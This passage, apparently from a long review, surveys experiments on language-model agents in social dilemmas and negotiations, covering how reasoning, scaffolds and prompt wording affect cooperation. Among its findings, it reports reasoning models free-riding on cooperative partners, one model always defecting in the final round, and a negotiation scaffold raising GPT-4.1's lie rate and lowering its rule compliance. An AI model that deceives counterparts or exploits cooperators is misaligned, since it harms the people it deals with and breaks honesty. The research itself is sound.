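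Rehm also made the game harder. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round, and one that runs out of fish and savings leaves the game permanently. Rehm tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. The table shows the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving.

| | Lake's capacity | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
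| Abundance | 100 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Pressure | Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

These models were newer than the ones in the original GovSim, but they often failed even with a full lake and no laws. A full lake can safely supply 50 tons a round, and five agents need only 35. Yet 27.5% of the groups without laws had no survivor after twelve rounds. The 52.5% is close to GPT-4o's 53.3% in 2024, but it came from a stricter test because agents could starve. The study left out the strongest models available in September 2026, so it can't show how they would do.

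The improvement under abundance is uncertain. It was significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The share of catches above the sustainable limit fell only from 20.8% to 19.8%, so if the laws did help, they may have done so more by sharing out the catch than by preventing overfishing.

Under fatal scarcity, the lake can eventually supply only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents but not five. One way to avoid starvation is to expel an agent. Across all three levels of scarcity, laws that would visibly expel a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed caps on catches.

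To find out why, Rehm had the models vote on one expulsion law under different conditions. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't remove the difference, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words.

Agents voted to expel themselves between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on the wording of a single sentence added to the prompt. Appeals to the community's interest made agents much more willing to expel themselves, but increased their willingness to expel others much less. Such a prompt therefore disadvantages the agent that follows it, as it did the high-SVO players in Port of Mars.

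Starting with savings helped groups survive without any member having to leave. Rehm gave some groups a shared treasury of 100 tons. Five agents need 7 tons a round more than the depleted lake can supply, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for fourteen rounds, which is longer than the game. Survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The other 29 groups still failed. The treasury distributed nothing unless the agents passed a law to share it, and sharing it couldn't save a group that kept overfishing.

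## Does step-by-step reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Reasoning can make agents less cooperative, mainly in games they play only once, where keeping the money pays more whatever the others do. In repeated games, recent reasoning models usually cooperate with partners that cooperate. The effect also depends heavily on whether the reasoning comes from a prompt or from training, because a model trained to reason also differs from an ordinary one in other ways.

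### What a contribution costs

Each of the N players in a public goods game starts with an endowment, and a multiplier sets how much the common pot grows before they share it. Each player's payoff is

endowment − own contribution + (multiplier / N) × total contributions.

Suppose four players have 100 points each, the multiplier is 2, and each player contributes either everything or nothing.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
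|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | – |
| 3 | 150 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | – | 100 |

A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back, so keeping the points always leaves the player with 50 more. Economists call this a dominant strategy. But the contribution also gives each of the other three players 50 points, so the group gains 100. If all four players keep their points, each ends up with 100 instead of the 200 they would each have if everyone contributed.

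### Asking GPT-4o to think it over

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play this game in 100 trials per condition. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. When it first had to write out five or six reasoning steps, the rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it was 33%.

They also tried reflection, in which the model answers and is then told, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 41%. This is weaker evidence than the chain-of-thought result, because a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so any push to change them would lower the cooperation rate. A control that only asked the model to answer again would show how much of the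 drop came from considering the outcomes.

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself. In one trial, the steps were to clarify the objective, analyse each choice, compare the outcomes, and finally "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The printed prompt contains no instruction for the model to maximise its own points, so in that trial at least, the chain of thought added a selfish goal as well as a calculation. That goal alone could explain the decision to keep the money.

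The paper's title comes from a 2012 study in which Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster contributed more. Psychologists still dispute whether that means people cooperate by instinct.

### Models trained to reason

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies, again with 100 trials of each game. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who receives double.

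| | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

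The reasoning version gave less in every game, but how much less varied widely. With reasoning, the OpenAI and Google models went from nearly always cooperating to rarely doing so, while Claude still cooperated over 90% of the time in the two dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so not all non-reasoning models are generous by default.

The researchers also tested whether models would give up their own points to punish others. In one game, a participant takes points from someone else, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model (81% against 100%), but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

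DeepSeek-R1 also demanded more as the responder in the ultimatum game. Its minimum acceptable offer averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3. R1 kept all its points in the two dilemmas, but it did not always maximise its own payoff. It gave away 28% of its points in the dictator game and was willing to give up 20 points to refuse an unequal offer.

### Free-riders in a mixed group

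Li and Shirado tested how reasoning models affect a group by having four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, in groups ranging from all GPT-4o to all o1. The agents didn't know the number of rounds. The all-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate, while the all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time throughout.

In groups with two of each model, the GPT-4o agents started at 95% and the o1 agents at 20%. The GPT-4o agents then cut their contributions and the o1 agents raised theirs somewhat, but the overall rate settled below 50%. Within a mixed group, the o1 agents earned more because they benefited from the others' contributions. But the more o1 agents a group contained, the less its members earned.

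All-GPT-4o groups reportedly earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups 740. These figures seem to count only a group's gain beyond its endowments. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and four agents can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the largest possible gain is 4,000. On that reading, GPT-4o groups made 98% of the possible contributions and o1 groups made 18.5%, which matches their behaviour. If the endowments, another 4,000 points, are included, GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as many points as o1 groups, rather than five times as many.

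### Groups that can reward and punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game in which agents could enforce cooperation. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Every agent also had another 20 tokens, which those in the group with sanctions could use to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

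The design comes from an experiment on human participants that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. By its final rounds, about 93% of participants had chosen the group with sanctions. They contributed an average of 18.3 tokens.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
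| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are ordinary models, and each contributed more than any reasoning model. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each, and the others come from five runs each.

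Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four types by behavior. The four ordinary models became more cooperative over time. The o1-mini agents became less cooperative, leaving the group that had sanctions and eventually contributing nothing. The low and medium settings of o3-mini barely changed, often sticking to a contribution of around 10 tokens. The high setting of o3-mini and o1-preview both switched between cooperating and defecting.

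The agents' written reasons differed in the same way. In one published example, a Llama agent contributes all 20 tokens. Its stated reasons are to raise the project's earnings and its own payoff, and to influence how others use their rewards and punishments. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions writes that nothing there enforces cooperation and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

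The o1-mini agent's arithmetic is correct. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only about 4.6, so contributing, as Llama does, pays off only if other agents respond with rewards or larger contributions. Llama's groups still earned more because their members made the same choice.

Larger contributions didn't always lead to higher payoffs. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, so the average payoff in this game is

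40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × average punishment tokens spent.

Agents running on o3-mini at high reasoning would have earned 47.5 a round from their contributions alone. Punishment reduced this to 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini also lost heavily to punishment and earned less than o1-preview. The claim that ordinary models did better is therefore well supported for contributions but less so for payoffs.

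### A prompt to reason is not the same as training to reason

Both papers treat reasoning as the likely cause of free-riding, but o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as a whole, including what it learned to do with its reasoning. A chain-of-thought prompt doesn't change a model's training, so Li and Shirado's experiment on GPT-4o is good evidence about prompted reasoning. Their comparison of GPT-4o with o1, however, could reflect any difference between the two models.

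*Corrupted by Reasoning* required every model to write out its reasoning, and the prompt for choosing a group included the instruction to "reason deeply". Llama and GPT-4o still made high contributions with this prompted chain of thought, so writing out reasons doesn't necessarily stop a model from cooperating. This is compatible with the drop that Li and Shirado found in GPT-4o, since the game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had many rounds, a visible history and sanctions.

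A better test of trained reasoning is to vary only how much a single model reasons. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking lowered cooperation in the two dilemmas by only 4 and 6 percentage points. o3-mini cooperated more as its reasoning setting increased, with average contributions rising from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although the 12.6 figure comes from one run.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides more such comparisons. Affonso tested 25 models on a set of games that included ten cooperation games, most of them ten rounds long. These are the cooperation rates for the three pairs.

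| | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The first two differences could easily be chance, and DeepSeek's is in the opposite direction. These averages cover many kinds of opponent, including some that always defect, so opposite effects could cancel out. That doesn't seem to have happened with Claude Haiku. With or without thinking, it cooperated 68% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and about 4–5% of the time after a defection. The ordinary versions also wrote a short explanation while deciding, so the comparison shows the effect of extended thinking relative to that, not to an immediate answer.

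Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it was a reasoning model. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. Both companies' models became better at reasoning over that period, so better reasoning can't by itself explain changes in opposite directions.

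### Why would deliberation lower cooperation?

The simplest explanation is that a model that works out the payoffs finds that keeping the money is the dominant strategy. If so, reasoning should raise cooperation in a game where cooperating is dominant. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes such a game, called the harmony game. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated about 60% of the time, sometimes defecting to match a partner's defection. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated every time.

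This supports the view that reasoning models follow the payoffs, though the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' reasoning, they still did better than the older ones, so some of the improvement seems to come from training rather than from longer reasoning during a game.

A second explanation is that longer answers reproduce textbook game theory. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example in economics, and a model that recognises it may repeat the usual conclusion that a rational player defects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o1-mini's agents appealed to Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own, 32 percentage points more often than agents of the cooperative type. But a model that worked out the answer itself might use the same term.

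Changing the multiplier could show whether a model is calculating its payoff or repeating the textbook answer. In the four-player game, a multiplier of 5 would return 125 points to a player for every 100 that player contributed, so a model that calculates should contribute, while one that repeats the textbook answer should keep its points. The harmony game is a similar test, and current models passed it. The experiments on o1 and on GPT-4o's long chains of thought did not include such a test.

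Some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put agents in a task where sharing freely was better than any trading strategy. The task had no market, yet OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private thoughts. This could come from a habit of treating interactions as negotiations, but not from a correct calculation of the payoffs. GPT-5-mini also described the task in the language of trade. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, rarely did, and its poor results came from a lack of skill instead.

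Li and Shirado suggest a related cause. Training on human approval may have made quick answers generous, while reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive approach from earlier programs that played poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This is a high-level guess that they don't test. Extended thinking had a small effect on Claude, which suggests that reasoning techniques don't necessarily carry over this approach.

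Whether defecting in a game played once is a mistake depends on the goal of the agent's owner, which Li and Shirado's prompts don't give. An owner who wants the most points from a single public goods game should prefer o1 to GPT-4o. In their game, an agent that contributes loses 50 points and gives the others 150 in total, so contributing is the better choice for any agent that values another player's point at more than a third of its own. That threshold corresponds to a social value orientation of about 18°, which is still within the individualistic range, so an agent doesn't have to be especially generous to contribute.

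Selfish calculation doesn't fully explain o1's behaviour either. Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when its endowment was larger, although keeping the money is the dominant strategy at any size. Calculation is probably the largest part of the explanation in one-off games, but the model's goal matters too. A chain of thought that compares the agent's own payoffs leads to free-riding. Under universalization, the agent considers what would happen if everybody acted alike, so it compares 200 points each if all contribute with 100 if none do.

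### Repeated games give reasoning a different answer

When the same players meet again, free-riding today can cost an agent their cooperation tomorrow. Suppose the other three players in the four-player game contribute until somebody free-rides, and never again afterwards. If p is the chance of another round after each one, an agent that always contributes can expect a total of

200 / (1 − p),

while one that free-rides from the start can expect

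250 + 100p / (1 − p).

Contributing is at least as good as not contributing whenever p is one third or more. Careful reasoning can therefore favour cooperation if the others respond to what the agent does, but contributing still loses money if they free-ride regardless.

De Melo and colleagues tested this kind of response in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2. The partners were scripted to be either generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection, or extortionate, cooperating just often enough to tempt the model into cooperating. The three reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The older models and human players together averaged 74% with generous partners.

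The newer models had to explain every decision, which the older ones did not do in the main experiment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trained reasoning. It still clearly shows that reasoning models can cooperate. So does Borah's shared-pool game, in which groups of GPT-5 agents and groups of o3 agents never exhausted the pool when all agents had equal power.

An agent that defects in the last round loses no future cooperation. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Defecting in the last round gains an agent only 2 points, compared with about 100 over the whole game, but a partner that expects it has a reason to defect one round earlier, and the same reasoning could end cooperation in earlier rounds too. Affonso's prompts also announced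 the number of rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten. Cooperation by GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 47% to 1.5%, so last-round defection doesn't require trained reasoning.

### How a long history can undo cooperation

Prompted reasoning has mixed effects in very long games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them there was a 99% chance of another round. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

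With a chain of thought and no visible history, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3% for Gemma-3-12B to 82% for Mistral-7B. When the agents could see only the previous round, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time. When they could see 80 rounds, five of the seven models still cooperated in every or nearly every round, but GPT-OSS-20B fell to 21%.

A longer history reduced cooperation more in the public goods game. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, contributed 75% of the time when shown the past two rounds and 4% when shown the past 80. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than 99% of the time in both conditions.

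When Liu and colleagues then removed the chain of thought, cooperation generally held up better. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B agents that could see 80 rounds cooperated 100% of the time when they answered directly and 6.9% when they reasoned first. This must be the trust game, because Llama agents cooperated fully in the other three games when they reasoned first. The researchers reported the game with the largest gap for each model, so this result was selected for its size.

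The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and the agents became much more cooperative. An agent that reasons step by step can list past defections and use them to justify another, so a few early defections can keep influencing its choices for many rounds.

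The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in public goods games. With 80 rounds visible, its contributions rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and its cooperation in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 35% to 100%. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned a general preference for cooperating as well as a habit of looking ahead.

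Prompts that emphasise the future may work only on some models. In *SODE* (2026), such a prompt made a reasoning model distinguish more sharply between generous and exploitative partners. Its score on this measure rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its cooperation with generous partners stayed high. The same prompt barely changed an ordinary model's behaviour.

Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), reasoning models contributed nothing in a repeated public goods game, even though they could punish free-riders. Once they could exchange free, non-binding messages, they coordinated perfectly. Their reasoning could therefore lead to either result, depending on whether they could find out each other's planned moves.

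## When does guided reasoning help agents agree?

Reasoning instructions can direct what an agent thinks about as well as how long it thinks, for example by telling it to predict the other side's next move or keep a list of what the other side seems to want. A plausible hypothesis is that reasoning helps when agents misunderstand each other or the consequences of their choices, and does harm when the obstacle is a temptation to defect.

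Guided reasoning has improved coordination and the quality of deals, mostly for models that did badly without it. It hasn't clearly increased the number of deals, and longer reasoning without guidance has helped little.

### Predicting the other player's move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a wide range of ten-round games with two options per player. The models did poorly in games where both players gained by making the same choice but each preferred a different one. The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet.

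Suppose two players score only when they choose the same option, which gives 10 points to the player who prefers it and 7 to the other. People who play repeatedly often take turns, which would earn each player 85 points over ten rounds. When GPT-4 played against a script that took turns in this way, it didn't follow the pattern. An agent that always chose its favourite would match the script in only five rounds and earn 50 points, so even a selfish player does better by coordinating.

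GPT-4 could predict the script's moves when asked, and it coordinated better when it had to state its prediction before choosing. This two-step prompt is called social chain-of-thought. In the version of the paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata and colleagues (2025) also tested the prompt with human partners and found that it improved both scores and coordination.

GPT-4 could therefore work out what the other player would do but didn't use this when choosing, much as GPT-4o-mini could calculate a safe harvest but still emptied the shared pool as king. The comparison doesn't show that predicting the other player's move was what helped, because without the prediction GPT-4 had to answer with a single token. Another kind of preliminary reasoning might have helped too.

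Information about its partner could make GPT-4 either more or less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. By default, after a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would behave this way, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three.

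The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the incentive to defect was too. An instruction to "think about the other player" could plausibly make an agent more exploitative or more forgiving. Knowing exactly what a partner will do can make the partner easier to exploit, and an innocent explanation for a defection can make it easier to forgive.

### Tracking what the other side wants

*PieArena*, published in February 2026, uses cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a firm and a consultant must agree on a start date, a division, an office, a salary, a signing bonus and housing costs within six rounds. The two sides value these terms differently, so a firm that offers the consultant's preferred office may be able to pay a lower salary. Neither side sees the other's priorities.

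The scaffold adds two private steps before each message. The model first updates a record of both sides' offers, where the opponent has conceded or held firm, and how much the opponent seems to value each issue, marking any guesses. It then plans its next message, looking for things it can give up easily that matter more to the opponent. The planning prompt also includes ordinary bargaining advice, such as starting with an ambitious offer, so the scaffold does more than improve understanding.

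Thirteen models each negotiated the consultant case with copies of themselves, in 20 runs with the scaffold and 20 without. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of the largest possible joint gain they achieved when they reached a deal. Pairs of business students averaged 87.4%.

| | Joint gain per deal, without scaffold | With scaffold | Deals in 20 runs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
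| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 19 → 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% | 20 → 18 |
| Grok-4 | 94.3% | 94.1% | 18 → 18 |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 18 → 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 19 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 20 → 12 |

The gains are smaller for models that start out stronger. Six of the thirteen models improved significantly, but the four with the best scores did not, partly because GPT-5 had only four percentage points left to gain. A model that scores low here can still do well in other negotiations. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest joint gains without the scaffold but ranked first when different models bargained against each other over several issues.

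The improvement in joint gain also leaves out failed negotiations. Across all thirteen models, the number of deals fell from 240 out of 260 without the scaffold to 222 with it. If failures count as zero, the average joint gain was 79% without the scaffold and 78% with it, so the better deals roughly offset the lost ones.

This comparison may be biased against the scaffold, because the researchers had screened the models partly on their ability to complete this case without it. A run also counted as a deal only if the software could verify the final contract, so some of the lost deals may be formatting errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for eight of the 18 lost deals. When different models bargained with each other across three other cases, the deal rate was about 92% without the scaffold and 91% with it.

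The extra text also seems to have overloaded some models. In the cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy fell from 80% to 57%. GPT-4.1's compliance with the rule against accepting a deal worse than walking away fell from 97.8% to 93.0%. Its lie rate rose from 33% to 46%, so a scaffold that helps an agent understand its opponent doesn't necessarily make the agent more honest.

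Business students also bargained with GPT-5 over the price of a property. GPT-5 took about 60% of the gain on average, and the scaffold did not significantly change its share. They negotiated only the price, so there were no trades between issues to find.

### Guessing without communication

If reasoning helps by removing misunderstanding, it should help most in a game with no conflict of interest. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) includes such a game. Two players who can't talk to each other each pick an item from a list, and they score only if they pick the same one. One such list is Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

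Raising the reasoning level of GPT-oss-120B didn't clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. Its long explanations often ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first item, which doesn't help the agents coordinate when the partner may see the list in a different order.

A more specific instruction worked better. The human results came from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and one prompt told the models that they and their partner were from the relevant city. On the Nottingham list above, the models then almost always chose Saturday night, as most people had when trying to match a partner. The Llama models' average score for guessing a partner's choice in Nottingham rose from 2.01 to 2.47, compared with 1.98 for people and about 1 for random choice. As with the universalization sentence, the improvement may come from the information the prompt supplied.

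These scores measure how often models agree with each other, so they can be misleading when the partner is a person. Another prompt asked the models for the option most unlike the others. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Most people trying to match a partner chose Florida. Two models given this prompt would therefore match each other nearly every time but usually fail to match a person.

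### Greedy and cooperative prompts on a bargaining table

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players see a board with several discs of different values and, without communicating, each assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

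Suppose a disc is worth v and there is a probability p that the other player will give it to the agent. The agent's expected payoff from claiming the disc is

pv − 0.2(1 − p)v,

and from giving it away is −0.2pv. A selfish agent should therefore claim the disc whenever p is above 1/7. An agent that wants the highest joint payoff should claim it only when p is above 1/2, because a clash costs the two players 0.4v between them. When p is between 1/7 and 1/2, the agent is tempted to claim a disc that it should leave for the sake of the joint payoff.

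The researchers had two GPT-oss models play against the recorded choices of university students. The greedy prompt was "Try to maximize your own payoff". With the cooperative prompt, they instructed the model to maximise the total for both players. With a third, they instructed it to anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs that player was unlikely to claim. These are the average payoffs.

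| | GPT-oss-20B: agent | GPT-oss-20B: human | GPT-oss-120B: agent | GPT-oss-120B: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| Greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Anticipate the other player | 24.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 |

The greedy prompt lowered the agent's own payoff on both models. A greedy strategy could have raised it, since a script that claimed every disc earned 37.5 against the same students and left them with −11.1. The models told to be greedy didn't find that strategy. The cooperative prompt slightly raised the agent's payoff.

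Instructing the agent to anticipate the other player increased the joint payoff by 3.4 points with the smaller model and 1.1 with the larger one. With the smaller model, the agent lost 4.2 points while the human gained 7.6. The prompt also steers the agent away from discs the other player probably wants, so the agent has to concede as well as predict.

With no added instruction, more reasoning made little difference to the joint payoff, which averaged 53.1 at the low reasoning level, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high. With the greedy prompt, the joint payoff rose from 46.6 at low to 51.0 at high, and both players gained. If reasoning simply made a temptation harder to resist, the human should have lost instead.

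A simple script that gave each disc to the nearer player did better than any of these prompts, with a joint payoff of 65.6 compared with 62.0 for the best GPT-oss result. Many of the students presumably used distance as a guide too, and an agent that knows a shared convention has less need to work out what its partner is thinking.

### Chain of thought in smaller models

*AgreeMate* (Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally, December 2024), a student project at the University of Maryland, was an early test of reasoning in price negotiations. The students had Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters haggle over items from 30 Craigslist listings, with and without a chain of thought. They report that the chain of thought led to more agreement, but they give the rates only in a chart.

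The terms of those deals were often poor. The average fairness score fell from 0.30 to −0.44, on a scale where 1 means a price midway between the buyer's and seller's targets, 0 means a price at either target, and a negative score means a price outside that range. The deals favoured buyers so heavily that the average price was slightly better for the buyer than the buyer's own target. The problem was worst with the smaller models, while the chain of thought seemed to make deals between larger ones fairer.

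Reasoning can fail to help a small model reach a deal. In one printed negotiation, two 8-billion-parameter models using a chain of thought haggled over a phone charger. The buyer opened at $8 and the seller refused. The seller came down in small steps to $8, but by then the buyer was offering only $7, and they ended without a deal. Two 70-billion-parameter models settled on $8 for the same item.

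*AgreeMate* is useful mainly as history, because the models are old and each pairing played only 30 negotiations.

### Which obstacles does reasoning remove?

The evidence better supports the part of the hypothesis about misunderstanding. This part fits the results for social chain-of-thought, the better deals in *PieArena*, and the large gains weaker models made with universalization. It also explains why strong models gain less, since they have fewer misunderstandings to correct. In the ultimatum game, where both players know the sum and the rules, instructions to consider the other side's beliefs made little difference. That fits too, but a small effect could have many explanations.

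The game of matching items from a list is the clearest exception. Misunderstanding was the only obstacle, yet longer reasoning didn't remove it, probably because a model can't calculate which item people in Nottingham find obvious. It needs to know this already and have a reason to use it. "Misunderstanding" therefore covers both failing to use a fact and not knowing it. Reasoning may help with the first problem, as with GPT-4's predictions, but it can't supply a missing fact.

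The claim about temptation is well supported for one-off games, where Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed much less to a public good after reasoning step by step. It is too strong as a general rule. Extended thinking only slightly reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation, many reasoning models cooperate in repeated games, and greedy agents in bargaining even became less harmful when they reasoned more.

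It is also too easy to make the hypothesis fit after the fact. If a scaffold helps, one can say that the agents must have misunderstood something, and if it does harm, that they must have been tempted. A fair test has to set the obstacle in advance. A one-off game with these payoffs for the agent would do this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10 | 0 |
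| Agent defects | 8 or 12 | 5 |

If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 8, the agent should cooperate when it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 5/7. If that payoff is 12, defecting is better for the agent whatever the partner does. Raising this one number therefore adds a temptation to defect against a cooperator and leaves the rest of the game the same.

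The partner would be a script that cooperates 90% of the time. The experimenter would tell half the agents this rate and show the rest only a record of the script's past choices with other players. Some agents would choose immediately, some would first predict the partner's move, and some would first write a description of the rules as long as the prediction. The experimenter would also ask each model for its prediction in a separate conversation, to measure what it understood without guided reasoning.

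If the hypothesis is right, predicting first should increase cooperation in the 8-point version when agents have only the record, make little difference when they have already been given the 90% figure, and reduce cooperation in the 12-point version. If predicting first also helps models whose separate predictions were already correct, those models were not using their predictions when they chose. If describing the rules works just as well, the benefit comes from writing anything before choosing.

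## Do the effects survive a change of wording, model or partner?

Researchers usually test a persona or an instruction in one wording, on a handful of models, and often with copies of the same agent as partners. Changing any of these can change the result. For example, rewriting a persona as a bulleted list cut one model's cooperation from 98% to 23% but barely changed another's.

A strong effect may keep its direction when the wording, model or partner changes. For example, disagreeable personas prevented nearly all deals whether the model was GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The size of an effect is much less dependable, so a percentage from one experiment is a poor guide to results with another prompt, model or partner.

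### One persona in three formats

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns and stays competitive.

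The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. They tested four models, none of which was its developer's strongest when the paper appeared in October 2026. The results table shows the changes in cooperation, in percentage points, and in each agent's average payoff per round.

| | Prose to list: cooperation | Prose to list: payoff | Prose to table: cooperation | Prose to table: payoff |
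|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.48 | −1.2 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −1.49 | −14.3 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −0.78 | −36.0 | −0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −0.01 | −7.7 | −0.14 |

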